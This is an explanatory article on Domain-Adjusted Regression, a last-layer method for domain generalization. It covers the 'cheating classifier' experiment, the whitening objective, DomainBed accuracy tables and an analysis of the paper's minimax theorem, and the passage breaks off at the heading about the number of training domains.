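# Domain-Adjusted Regression and whether ordinary training already learns features good enough for new domains

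## What does the paper claim, and what experiment supports it?

Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE) is a method for fitting the last layer of a neural network so that the network predicts well on kinds of data absent from its training. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) proposed it in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, where they also report an experiment on why networks fail on new kinds of data. They state their broader claim tentatively in the second half of the title, "ERM May Already Learn Features Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Generalization". They suggest that ordinary training (ERM) often gives a network the information it needs for unfamiliar data, and that the failures come from how the last layer uses that information.

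All three authors were at Carnegie Mellon University, and Elan Rosenfeld was the first author. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in February 2022 and revised it in October. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* appears in the programme of the Workshop on Distribution Shifts at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference.

### Domains, features and the last layer

Supervised learning starts from labelled examples, pairs of an input x (a picture) and a label y ("dog"). The ordinary way to train is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the predictor f with the smallest average error on the training examples,

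(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on one example. This tends to work when future inputs resemble the training data. It often fails when future inputs are out-of-distribution, that is, drawn from a different distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, give the examples of self-driving cars in unfamiliar weather and of medical systems that work in one hospital and not in the next.

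A domain is one source or style of data, such as photographs or sketches. In domain generalization, the learner has labelled data from several domains and must predict well on a new one, from which it has no data during training. This differs from unsupervised domain adaptation, where the learner can use unlabelled inputs from the new domain.

Researchers have proposed many special training methods for this problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, and compared eight of them with plain ERM on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. It is unclear why ERM does so well. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021) tested a classic theory of learning across domains and found that it does not tightly explain the accuracy of ERM networks on new domains.

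Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write a predictor as f = w ∘ φ. The featurizer φ turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, and the classifier w turns the features into a prediction. In a deep network, φ is everything before the last layer and w is the last layer. The last layer is linear, so it scores each class with a weighted sum of the features, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A ResNet-50, the image network in these experiments, computes 2,048 features per image.

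Suppose such a network does badly on sketches after training on photographs. The fault could lie in φ: a common explanation is that networks learn shortcuts, such as recognising a bird by the water behind it, so their features carry the wrong information for a domain without backgrounds. But φ could also be good and w bad. The network may compute both the bird's outline and the water, while the last layer relies on the water because it predicted birds well in training.

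If the features are bad, the whole network has to be trained in some new way, but if only the last layer is bad, it is enough to fit a new linear classifier, which takes far less compute. Most of the special methods take the first approach, at least implicitly. For example, invariant risk minimization trains the entire network towards features on which the same last layer is best in every training domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the usual test, training a network end to end and scoring it on a new domain, measures features and classifier together. To their knowledge, nobody had asked directly which of the two was the problem. They grant that both could be better, and ask which is currently the main bottleneck.

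### The cheating classifier

The authors took their datasets and procedure from DomainBed, which uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each dataset, they set one domain aside as the test domain and finetuned the network with ERM on the others. In each of three trials, they tried five random choices of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-back images from the training domains, so the test domain did not influence the features.

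They then froze the features and fitted a new last layer by logistic regression, this time on labelled images from both the training domains and the test domain. They call this "cheating" because domain generalization forbids training on the test domain. They split the images in every domain at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the classifier was tested on images it had not seen, but had trained on others from the same domain. They fitted the layer with 3,000 steps of gradient descent and did not use a validation set.

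For comparison they also let a whole network cheat, training features and last layer on all domains at once. This imitates a world in which the test domain holds no surprises. The set-ups differ only in which data reach which part of the network:

| Set-up | Data that shape the features | Data that fit the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM | ImageNet, training domains | Training domains |
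| Cheating classifier | ImageNet, training domains | Training domains and test domain |
| Cheating on pretrained features | ImageNet only | Training domains and test domain |
| Cheating with the whole network | ImageNet, all domains | All domains |

The cheating classifier, which replaces only the last layer, beat the baseline of heavily regularized ERM on the same features by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. That closed most of the gap to the whole network trained on all domains. If ERM had learned features that do not carry over to new domains, a new last layer should have helped little, and the whole network, which was free to adapt its features, should have done much better.

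The round figure cannot hold in every domain. In DomainBed, plain ERM already scored 97.8% on the photographs in PACS, a dataset that also includes art, cartoons and sketches, so only about two points were left to gain. On the quick drawings in DomainNet, a much larger dataset with 345 classes, it scored 12.8%.

On a few domains the whole network stayed about 5 points ahead of the cheating classifier. The authors reply that a linear classifier gives only a lower bound on what the features allow, since a nonlinear one on the same features might do better. On some other domains the cheating classifier did better. A network trained end to end could in principle arrive at the same features and the same last layer, so its score reflects particular training runs and is not a true upper limit. Each average covers three trials, so small differences in either direction mean little, unlike gaps of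 10 points or more.

### Is it only the number of features?

The result might only reflect the number of features. With enough of them, a linear classifier can fit almost any labeled pattern, whatever the features represent. In the extreme case, a very large network behaves like a kernel method with universal approximation power, and a linear classifier on its features would do well even if finetuning had taught the network nothing useful. The authors tested this explanation by fitting a cheating classifier on the features of the ImageNet network before any finetuning. That network has just as many features, so if their number alone explained the result, the classifier should have done equally well.

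They did not, though the authors described the result differently in different versions of the paper. The February 2022 version reported a similar but weaker effect on pretrained features, while the October version said that cheating "does *not* ensure good performance on pretrained features". Both descriptions can be true of the same results. According to the appendix to an earlier version, the cheating classifier on pretrained features often still beat the ERM baseline by a large margin, though usually by less than on finetuned features, and on DomainNet the pretrained features were clearly insufficient.

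So the control rules out the number of features as the full explanation, and finetuning on the training domains adds something that helps on a domain outside the training data. But where pretrained features with cheating already beat ordinary ERM, part of the 10 to 15 points comes from having labels from the test domain, on top of what the network had learned from ImageNet. The "ERM features" here also come from a network trained on a very large photograph collection before it was finetuned on the benchmark, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the same of a network trained from scratch on a few thousand images.

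The authors also tested smaller numbers of features. Accuracy mostly fell for all methods, though it sometimes rose, and the overall pattern held. The cheating classifier's advantage over ordinary ERM narrowed when very few features remained. These results again suggest that the effect does not require thousands of dimensions, although its size partly depends on them. Accuracy fell much more with the pretrained features, but that comparison is uneven because the authors reduced those features by random projection, which discards information without regard to the task. They call the drop unsurprising.

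### A good classifier exists, but can training find it?

The experiment shows that some linear classifier on these features does well on the test domain. Domain generalization also requires a procedure that picks such a classifier using only the training domains.

A network can learn features good enough for a new domain and still have a last layer that fails there. Suppose it computes two features, shape and background, each equal to +1 or −1, and both always match the label in every training domain. A last layer that reads only the shape or only the background then makes no mistakes in training. If the background is random in the test domain, the layer that reads shape is still always right, but the one that reads background is right only half the time. A few labelled images from the test domain would show which layer is better, but more training images of the same kind would not. Using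 several training domains is meant to help by including some in which the background varies, but this works only if the new domain differs from the training domains in ways they already differ from each other. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that every method of domain generalization rests on an assumption about what stays constant across domains, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

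The authors conclude that the bottleneck is "learning a simple, robust predictor". The training domains may contain enough information to choose a good last layer, with existing methods using it poorly, or the information may be missing from them and have come from the test labels. The cheating experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the only difference between the cheating classifier and the ERM classifier is that the cheating one had those labels. DARE assumes the first explanation, so its accuracy without test labels is better evidence of which is right.

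In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried an "oracle" that uses labelled data from the test domain only to choose among 20 finished training runs. On the four datasets that Rosenfeld and colleagues use (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet), this changed ERM's average accuracy very little. The largest gain was on PACS, from 85.7% to 87.1%, and accuracy on Office-Home fell slightly. Using test labels to fit the last layer raises accuracy far more than using them to choose between networks. Apparently, repeating ordinary training with different settings rarely produces such a good last layer.

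The choice of datasets also favours the existence claim. A single classifier can serve all domains only if the right label for a given input is the same in each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz judge that this probably holds for every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, an artificial set of digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Colored MNIST is not among the four datasets used here. *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* (2025) similarly argues that researchers have found pooled ERM hard to beat mainly on data where the inputs shift and the labelling rule stays fixed. When the rule shifts, a classifier that also receives information about the domain does better. Rosenfeld and colleagues conjecture that their finding holds for many applications, but they leave open which other settings it covers. One would expect it to fail first on data where the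 labelling rule shifts.

### How many labels is "a small amount"?

A sentence in the abstract of the October version states that retraining only the last layer will give excellent performance, given "a small amount of data" from the new domain. The abstract in the NeurIPS listing lacks this sentence.

The cheating classifier trained on 80% of the test domain, which is a substantial amount of data. Based on the image counts in *Prompt Vision Transformer for Domain Generalization* (2022), that is about 1,100 labelled images for the smallest domain in the four datasets, about 3,100 for the sketches in PACS, and about 138,000 for the real photographs in DomainNet. The number of images per class is more modest in some domains. The art domain of Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in 65 classes, has about 30 labelled training images per class, compared with about 400 for the DomainNet photographs.

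The experiments did not vary the number of labels, so they don't show how few would be enough. The promise also concerns retraining on the new data alone, while the cheating classifier was also trained on all the training domains. With 2,048 weights per class and only a handful of examples, a linear classifier can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. The promise is a reasonable guess, and later work on last-layer retraining tested versions of it directly.

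Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already remarked that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a small set of them. The cheating experiment adds a reason to think that those labels are needed only to train the last layer.

### The case for separate study

Based on this experiment, the authors propose that researchers work on features and classifiers separately. Training a whole network involves many choices, any of which can account for a difference between two methods, and fixing the features removes much of that variation. It also saves computation, because a benchmark could include ready-made featurizers, larger than most academic groups could afford to train, and researchers could then compare classifiers on them with little computation. Fixing the features also makes theory easier, because the remaining problem is a simple parametric one, for which classical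 statistics can give guarantees that are not available for a deep network as a whole.

The first two benefits depend on the empirical claim. If the features lacked the needed information, all classifiers would stop improving at about the same accuracy, and a benchmark of frozen features would measure very little. The theoretical benefit depends less on the claim, though a guarantee about the last layer is only as useful as the features that layer receives.

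Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that complicated regularization of an entire network may be unnecessary where something simpler works, but they don't want the last layer to stay linear forever. They also don't want to give up end-to-end training, and they state in a footnote that both approaches have merit. Features can be good enough for prediction without corresponding to anything meaningful in the image, and training the whole system together may be necessary to make them correspond.

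## How does Domain-Adjusted Regression work, and how accurate is it?

Like the cheating classifier, DARE fits a new last layer on features ERM has already learned, but it uses no data from the test domain. It assumes every domain distorts one shared set of underlying features in its own way. If a simple operation can undo these distortions, one linear classifier should work for all domains.

### The objective

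Within a domain e, the features have a mean μₑ (the average feature vector) and a covariance matrix Cₑ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The method whitens the features by multiplying them by Wₑ = Cₑ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of that matrix, which gives each feature variance one and removes the correlations between them. A feature that varies twice as much in paintings as in photographs then has the same scale in both. Rosenfeld and colleagues compare this to a separate batch normalization for each domain, although batch normalization, a standard network component, rescales features one at a time and so leaves their correlations in place.

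For k classes and frozen features x, DARE looks for a matrix of weights β that solves

minimize Σₑ E[ℓ(βᵀWₑx, y)]

subject to softmax(βᵀWₑμₑ) = (1/k, …, 1/k) for every training domain e.

Here E is the average over the examples of domain e, ℓ is the loss used in logistic regression, and softmax turns the k class scores into probabilities. Each domain has its own Wₑ, but all domains share β.

Full whitening would also subtract each domain's average feature vector, μₑ, but nobody knows the test domain's average in advance. The constraint makes the subtraction unnecessary by requiring μₑ to give every class the same score in each training domain. Because the scores are linear, the scores of x are those of x − μₑ plus those of μₑ, and adding the same number to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The means of the training domains therefore have no effect on predictions, and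 the hope is that this holds approximately for a new domain.

The problem is convex, so an optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it can when training a whole network. In practice, Domain-Adjusted Regression replaces the constraint with a penalty of weight λ, and it averages the loss within each domain before averaging across domains, so a small domain counts as much as a large one. Many domains have fewer images than the network has features, so their sample covariance has no inverse. The method therefore mixes the sample covariance with the identity matrix, which gets a weight of 10%, or 1% on the much larger DomainNet.

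### Guessing the covariance of the test domain

Classifying an image from a new domain ideally requires that domain's whitening matrix. Computing the matrix requires no labels, but it requires a sample of images from the new domain, which domain generalization does not provide. DARE instead uses the average of the training domains' matrices, W̄, and predicts softmax(βᵀW̄x). This works well if the new domain distorts the features about as much as the training domains do on average.

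Once W̄ is fixed, βᵀW̄ is an ordinary linear last layer. DARE needs each image's domain label only during training. At test time, it is the same kind of classifier as ERM's, with different weights.

If unlabelled images from the test domain are available, the method can use their covariance instead of a guess. Rosenfeld and colleagues then drop the constraint and call the setting "just-in-time" unsupervised domain adaptation, because the classifier needs no retraining when the new images arrive. In their experiments, this version did not outperform methods designed for unsupervised domain adaptation. They suspect they had too few images, which is plausible because the covariance of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate.

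### A worked example

DARE is meant to improve on its main alternative, invariant prediction, which uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain.

Suppose two independent hidden quantities, shape and texture, each have mean zero and variance one, and the label is their sum plus noise. The network always measures shape correctly. It measures texture correctly in photographs but doubles it in paintings. Excess risk is the mean squared difference between a predictor and the true regression function, which here is shape plus texture.

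Whitening divides measured texture by 1 in photographs and by 2 in paintings. This recovers the true texture in both, so DARE learns a weight of 1 on each quantity. For a new domain, DARE multiplies measured texture by 0.75, the average of 1 and 1/2. If the new domain scales texture by s, the excess risk is (0.75s − 1)². The invariant predictor discards texture because the relation between texture and the label differs between the training domains, and its excess risk is 1 for any s. Pooled least squares, which is ERM with squared error, gives measured texture a weight of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, the average scale divided by the average squared scale. Its excess risk is (0.6s − 1)².

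| Predictor | Weight on measured texture | Excess risk at s = 1.5 | Excess risk at s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARE with the averaged guess | 0.75 | 0.016 | 1.56 |
| DARE with the true test covariance | 1/s | 0 | 0 |
| Invariant predictor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled least squares | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

When the guess is close, aligning texture is far better than discarding it, but the advantage over the invariant predictor disappears once s exceeds about 2.67. DARE does not beat ERM at either scale in the table, although it would for s below about 1.48. Averaged over the two training domains, DARE's test-time weights give an excess risk of 0.156, compared with 0.1 for pooled least squares. DARE's weights cannot beat least squares on this average, because least squares finds the single linear predictor with the lowest average error on those domains. With a fixed guess, DARE can beat least squares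 only in a domain that differs from the training mixture in a favourable way.

The constraint has had no effect so far because all the means were zero. It matters once we add a third quantity, brightness, which also has variance one and contributes to the label with weight 1. Its mean is 1 in photographs and −1 in paintings, and the network measures it correctly in both. For regression, the constraint requires the prediction at each domain's mean to be zero. In photographs, that prediction equals the model's weight on brightness, so the weight must be zero.

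If brightness has mean m in the test domain, ignoring it adds 1 + m² to the excess risk, which can be large. With m = 1 and s = 1.5, DARE's total is about 2.02. The invariant predictor stays at 1 because it keeps brightness, whose relation to the label never changed. Ignoring brightness reduces the risk only if the network's measurement of it is off by a factor of more than 2 in the new domain. The constraint protects against large changes in directions where the training means already differ.

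### Accuracy on four datasets

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared DARE with four other ways of fitting a last layer. In each of three trials, all five methods used the same ERM features. "ERM" here means an ordinary last layer refitted on those features. Reweighted ERM gives each domain equal weight regardless of size. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a form of invariant prediction, and GroupDRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors. The table shows mean accuracy in percent on each held-out domain.

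| Dataset and test domain | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home: Art | 61.4 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 64.7 |
| Office-Home: Clipart | 52.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Office-Home: Product | 74.6 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| Office-Home: Real | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| PACS: Art | 84.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 85.6 |
| PACS: Cartoon | 79.5 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
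| PACS: Photo | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| PACS: Sketch | 74.9 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 76.7 |
| VLCS: C (Caltech) | 97.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| VLCS: L (LabelMe) | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| VLCS: S (SUN) | 71.9 | 73.4 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| VLCS: V (VOC) | 76.1 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| DomainNet: Clipart | 57.6 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 57.8 | 61.7 |
| DomainNet: Infograph | 17.9 | 19.1 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 19.3 |
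| DomainNet: Painting | 44.7 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 45.3 | 47.4 |
| DomainNet: Quickdraw | 12.6 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| DomainNet: Real | 59.0 | 61.8 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| DomainNet: Sketch | 48.6 | 49.9 | 49.8 | 47.9 | 51.4 |

DARE's mean accuracy is higher than ERM's in 15 of the 18 domains. The gains are clearest on Office-Home, at about 3 points in every domain, and average about 2.3 points on DomainNet and 1 point on PACS. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, DARE's average is slightly below ERM's, mainly because of LabelMe, where DARE reaches 62.5% and ERM 66.1%. That loss seems inconsistent with the abstract's description of DARE as "consistently achieving equal or better performance".

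Because all methods share the same features, the evaluation used paired tests, which compare two methods trial by trial. DARE beat ERM at the 10% significance level in 12 of the 18 domains, and chance alone would produce about two such results. The improvement is probably real, though each domain had only three trials.

The gain is also much smaller than the 10 to 15 points that the cheating classifier gained. DARE's largest gain in any domain is 4.1 points, on DomainNet clipart. Using the training domains better therefore recovers some of the accuracy that the test labels provided, but most of it is still missing.

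These figures are not comparable with published DomainBed scores because Rosenfeld and colleagues, to save computation, tried fewer hyperparameter settings than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 88.1% for an ordinary ERM network on PACS art, above DARE's 85.6%, but the difference could come from the features rather than the last layer. Tuning can matter a great deal on these datasets. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) adjusted ERM's training length, validation split, initialization and regularization, and their improved baseline outperformed every leading method on the DomainBed datasets.

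### Which parts of DARE matter?

Rosenfeld and colleagues removed the parts of DARE one at a time. Without whitening, accuracy fell in almost all cases, though they expect this might reverse under much larger shifts. Accuracy also fell without the constraint (λ = 0), but it was nearly the same for any λ of about 1 or more. Estimating the test domain's mean from the training domains, as DARE does for the covariance, worked substantially worse than using the constraint, because the means differ too much between domains.

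Weighting domains equally also accounts for some of the improvement. On DomainNet, ERM averages 40.1%, Reweighted ERM 41.9% and DARE 42.4%, so reweighting achieves most of DARE's gain without whitening or a constraint. On Office-Home, the averages are 66.0%, 67.0% and 69.2%, so reweighting explains only about a third of the gain.

Whitening also made the domains more alike, as measured by fitting the best linear classifier for each domain separately and comparing the classifiers' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two weight vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average similarity rose in every reported case. With PACS sketches as the test domain it rose from 0.79 to 0.90, and with Office-Home art from 0.60 to 0.69. The largest increases were on VLCS, for example from 0.20 to 0.60 with Caltech held out. Yet DARE did not improve average accuracy on VLCS,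 so closer agreement between the domains' classifiers is not enough to make a shared one more accurate on a new domain.

To test the covariance guess, they compared W̄ with the matrix computed from the test domain's own images. The error, which is the squared size of the difference divided by the squared size of the test domain's matrix, was between 0.016 and 0.094 in 11 of the 12 domains they list, and 0.217 for PACS sketches. An error of 0.217 means the difference is almost half the size of the test domain's matrix. The low values may make the guess look somewhat better than it is, because mixing every covariance with the identity makes the whitening matrices similar in directions where the features hardly vary.

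The guess's error on LabelMe was only 0.039, so a poor guess does not explain the loss there. On PACS sketches, where the guess was worst, DARE's mean was still 1.8 points above ERM's, although the uncertainty is larger than that gain.

### IRM and GroupDRO on frozen features

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, where each method trained the whole network, IRM and GroupDRO did much worse than ERM on DomainNet. On the clipart domain, ERM scored 58.4%, IRM 51.0% and GroupDRO 47.8%. With frozen features, however, IRM's mean is higher than ERM's in 13 of the 18 domains, and GroupDRO's is higher than ERM's in 12. On DomainNet clipart, IRM leads ERM by 3.3 points.

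Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that when these methods train a whole network, they may learn worse features or be harder to optimize. They conclude that when the methods help, it is most likely by producing a better linear classifier. This fits their proposal to study features and classifiers separately.

IRM's benefit, though, seems to have little to do with invariance. IRM's average is within half a point of Reweighted ERM's on all four datasets, and its accuracy tended to fall as the authors increased the weight of the invariance penalty. They attribute most of its advantage over ERM to weighting the domains equally.

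### When does information about the domain help?

*Domain Generalization* also formalizes its argument that ERM is hard to beat mainly when the labelling rule stays the same across domains (covariate shift), and not when the rule changes (posterior drift). It compares pooled ERM, which learns a classifier f(x), with "domain-informed" ERM, which learns f(x, m), where m is a description of the domain that is also available at test time.

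Let γ(x, m) be the gap between the probabilities of the most likely label and the next most likely one, given x and m. The advantage of the best domain-informed classifier over the best pooled one then satisfies

E[γ · 1{they disagree}] ≤ pooled error − domain-informed error ≤ P(they disagree).

The description is therefore valuable when it often changes the best prediction and the new prediction is confident. Under covariate shift, it never changes the best prediction, so the advantage is zero. A description can still help a classifier too simple to represent the best rule. For example, suppose the correct threshold is 1 in a domain with inputs between 0 and 2, and 5 in a domain with inputs between 4 and 6. A classifier that uses one threshold at a time can be correct in both domains only if its threshold depends on the domain.

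The two cases can occur together in DARE's setting. A picture of a dog is labelled "dog" in every domain, but the relation between the network's features and the label can change. In the worked example, a measured texture of 1 adds 1 to the label in photographs and only 0.5 in paintings. Knowing the domain's covariance lets DARE correct for this change, which is why DARE with the true test covariance has no excess risk. The averaged guess contains no information about the particular test domain, so it cannot give the same benefit.

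The paper's largest effect is on sentiment ratings, where each annotator is a domain and annotators often disagree about the same sentence. Adding the annotator's demographic profile to the input of BERT, a language model, raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. A gain this large warrants some caution because the profile has about a dozen attributes and may nearly identify individual annotators. On Amazon reviews from reviewers not seen in training, adding other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

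How the classifier uses the description also matters. With frozen language features, adding the annotator's profile raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 45.9% to 46.4% and a small nonlinear network's from 55.1% to 78.5%. A linear classifier that receives the description as extra inputs can only use it to add a fixed amount to each class's score. The description cannot change each feature's weight, which whitening can do.

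On PACS, the choice of features affected accuracy far more than adding a description of the image style. *Domain Generalization* reports 98.6% for a pooled linear classifier on frozen features from a large version of CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images, both with and without the description. DARE averaged 84.9% on its ResNet-50 features. This gap of almost 14 points is much larger than any difference between last-layer methods on the ResNet-50 features, although CLIP's training images probably included many drawings and cartoons, which would make these domains less new to it.

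## What do the paper's theorems guarantee?

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove theorems about the weights DARE learns, its worst-case error in a new domain, the number of training domains it needs, and the value of unlabelled test data. All of them assume the same statistical model of how domains differ. Short calculations from the paper's formulas show that the worst-case theorem and the theorem on the number of domains guarantee less than their wording suggests.

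### The model

Behind each example the model places d latent variables ε, numbers that nobody observes directly, such as shape, texture and brightness in the earlier worked example. In domain e,

ε = ε₀ + bₑ,

where ε₀ varies from example to example with mean zero, and bₑ is the domain's average. The label depends on ε in the same way everywhere. For regression, y = β*ᵀε + η, where β* holds the true weights and η is independent noise with mean zero. For two classes, the label is 1 when β*ᵀε + η is at least zero and η follows a logistic distribution, which amounts to ordinary logistic regression on ε. The network's features are a distorted version of the latent variables,

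x = Aₑε,

with a d × d matrix Aₑ for each domain. Domains can therefore differ in their averages, their distortions and the distribution of ε₀, but never in β*.

The theorems assume that ERM features are already good enough and concern only the choice of last layer. If Aₑ is invertible, the linear function β*ᵀAₑ⁻¹x recovers β*ᵀε exactly, so every domain has a linear last layer that predicts as well as any predictor could. The theorems also assume that the distortion is linear and identical for every image in a domain.

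Under the model, the best weights after correct whitening are β* in every domain, so classifiers fitted to each domain separately should have a cosine similarity of 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured values near 0.6 on VLCS. Sampling error would lower the similarity even if the model were exactly right, but values this low suggest that the model fits VLCS only loosely.

### Why whitening needs an extra assumption

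DARE has to undo Aₑ without seeing ε. The scale of the latent variables is arbitrary, so we can give ε₀ identity covariance, and the features then have covariance Cₑ = AₑAₑᵀ. This does not determine Aₑ, because for any rotation R, the distortion AₑR gives the features the same covariance, (AₑR)(AₑR)ᵀ = AₑRRᵀAₑᵀ = Cₑ. Whitening therefore recovers the latent variables only up to a rotation. If the first whitened coordinate is shape in photographs and texture in paintings, no shared set of weights will work for both.

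Rosenfeld and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that Vₑ is the same in all domains, where Aₑ = UₑSₑVₑᵀ is the singular value decomposition. Every matrix has such a decomposition, which rotates by Vₑᵀ, stretches along the axes by Sₑ and rotates again by Uₑ. The definition of ε can absorb a shared V, which leaves Aₑ = UₑSₑ. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Cₑ then determine both factors, except for the sign and order of the eigenvectors, so the domains must also share a convention for those.

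The theory then whitens with Sₑ⁻¹Uₑᵀ, which recovers ε. The usual symmetric inverse square root, UₑSₑ⁻¹Uₑᵀ, would give Uₑε instead, so a shared classifier would in general work only if Uₑ were also the same in every domain.

The assumption holds when Aₑ is constant across domains. That case is close to the setting of anchor regression, an earlier method that protects linear models against shifts added to their inputs. Domain-Adjusted Regression and anchor regression solve the same regression problem if the feature covariance is fixed, the labels average zero in every domain, and anchor regression's penalty grows without limit.

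### The weights that DARE learns

Once whitening has recovered ε, the DARE constraint for regression requires βᵀbₑ = 0 in each training domain. The excess risk of β in domain e is

E[(βᵀε − β*ᵀε)²] = ‖β − β*‖² + ((β − β*)ᵀbₑ)²,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Under the constraint, the last term equals (β*ᵀbₑ)², which does not depend on β. DARE therefore finds the vector closest to β* among those perpendicular to every bₑ. The answer is the orthogonal projection

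β̂ = Π̂β*,

where Π̂ removes whatever lies along the training means and leaves the rest alone. In the worked example, β* = (1, 1, 1) and the means differ only in brightness, so β̂ = (1, 1, 0).

The constraint removes at most one direction from the feature space for each training domain. That is at most three of the 2,048 directions on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, which each have three training domains, and at most five on DomainNet, which has five.

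If ε is Gaussian, the solution for logistic regression is αΠ̂β*, where 0 < α ≤ 1. The variables that DARE ignores act as extra noise, which shrinks the fitted weights. This lowers the classifier's confidence but does not change which of two classes it predicts. Rosenfeld and colleagues found empirically that the result holds approximately when the variables are independent and symmetric around zero.

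### The worst-case theorem

A predictor is minimax if no other predictor has a smaller worst-case loss. We can picture a game in which the learner commits to weights β̂ and a guessed whitening matrix W̄. An adversary sees both and then picks the test domain's distortion A′ and mean b′ to maximize the excess risk.

Let Δ = (W̄A′)ᵀ − I, which is zero when the guess is exactly right. The excess risk is ‖v‖² + (vᵀb′)², where v = β̂ + Δβ̂ − β*. If the adversary can choose any mean b′ of length up to ρ, the worst choice points along v and makes the excess risk (1 + ρ²)‖v‖².

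Call p = Π̂β* the part of the true weights that DARE keeps, and q = β* − p the part it drops. For DARE, v = Δp − q. An unrestricted adversary could make this as long as it liked, so the theorem imposes two limits:

- The part of Δp that leaks into the dropped directions has length at most B‖p‖, for a fixed constant B.
- Δp as a whole is shorter than p. Equivalently, the true weights, applied to the kept directions with the guessed whitening, still predict that part of the signal better than zero would.

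B is zero when the error in the guess does not mix kept and dropped directions, as happens when all domains share Uₑ and the guess is an average.

The adversary may still stretch the dropped directions without limit. Any predictor that puts weight on them has unbounded risk, and so does any predictor whose weights in the kept directions point away from p, because the limits apply only to Δp. Only multiples of p survive. Expanding the square gives ‖v‖² = ‖Δp‖² + ‖q‖² − 2qᵀΔp, and since ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² = ‖β*‖², DARE's worst-case excess risk is

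(1 + ρ²)(‖β*‖² + 2B‖p‖‖q‖).

The formula is exact for B up to 1. Raising B above 1 doesn't help the adversary, because the leak cannot be longer than Δp. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that DARE is minimax.

### Always predicting zero

A predictor with all weights equal to zero has v = −β*, whatever the distortion. Its worst-case excess risk is therefore (1 + ρ²)‖β*‖².

At B = 0 this equals DARE's worst case. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge the tie in the last line of their proof, and note that DARE's risk approaches this value but never reaches it, because Δp must be strictly shorter than p. But minimax compares worst-case bounds, so both predictors are minimax. So is αp for every α between 0 and 1, including a predictor whose weights are DARE's divided by a thousand. The theorem therefore gives a reason to drop the directions along which the training means lie, but doesn't show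 that using the remaining directions helps.

For B above 0, DARE's worst case is larger than that of the zero predictor whenever p and q are both nonzero, so the minimax claim fails. Suppose the label is shape plus brightness, and the network measured both correctly in training. The training means differed in brightness, so DARE uses only shape, with weight 1. Let B = 0.5, and let the new domain have mean zero and measure shape as

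1.86 × shape − 0.5 × brightness.

Both limits hold here, because Δp = (0.86, −0.5) has a squared length of 0.99 and the leak is exactly 0.5. DARE's error is 0.86 × shape − 1.5 × brightness, so its excess risk is 0.86² + 1.5² ≈ 2.99, compared with 2 for predicting zero. The brightness measurement does not affect DARE, and setting it to shape + 0.93 × brightness also satisfies the shared-V assumption.

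Shrinking DARE's weights does not make the claim true, because for any α above 0, a small leak of size t can raise the worst case by an amount proportional to t, while the offsetting reduction is only proportional to t².

A slightly stricter limit would repair the theorem at B = 0. Suppose the adversary must keep ‖Δp‖ ≤ c‖p‖ for some c below 1. The worst case for αp, with α between 0 and 1, is then

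(1 + ρ²)((1 − α(1 − c))²‖p‖² + ‖q‖²),

which is smallest at α = 1, DARE's regression solution. In the example with c = 0.5 and no shift in the mean, DARE's worst case is 1.25, compared with 2 for predicting zero. This version makes explicit that DARE's advantage depends on a reasonably good guess of the test domain's covariance.

Both versions handle new kinds of variation by assuming that this variation is limited. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study how well any method can do when the test domain shifts in directions that the training domains never did. Their model is also linear, but it allows a hidden variable to affect both the inputs and the label, whereas DARE rules this out by assuming independent noise. Several sets of parameters can then fit the training data equally well, so they take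 the worst case over those parameters as well as over test domains. They prove that existing robust methods are suboptimal in this setting. Anchor regression, for example, protects only against shifts along the directions in which the training means moved. On gene expression data, the existing methods fell further behind as more of the test data came from unseen environments.

### How many training domains are enough?

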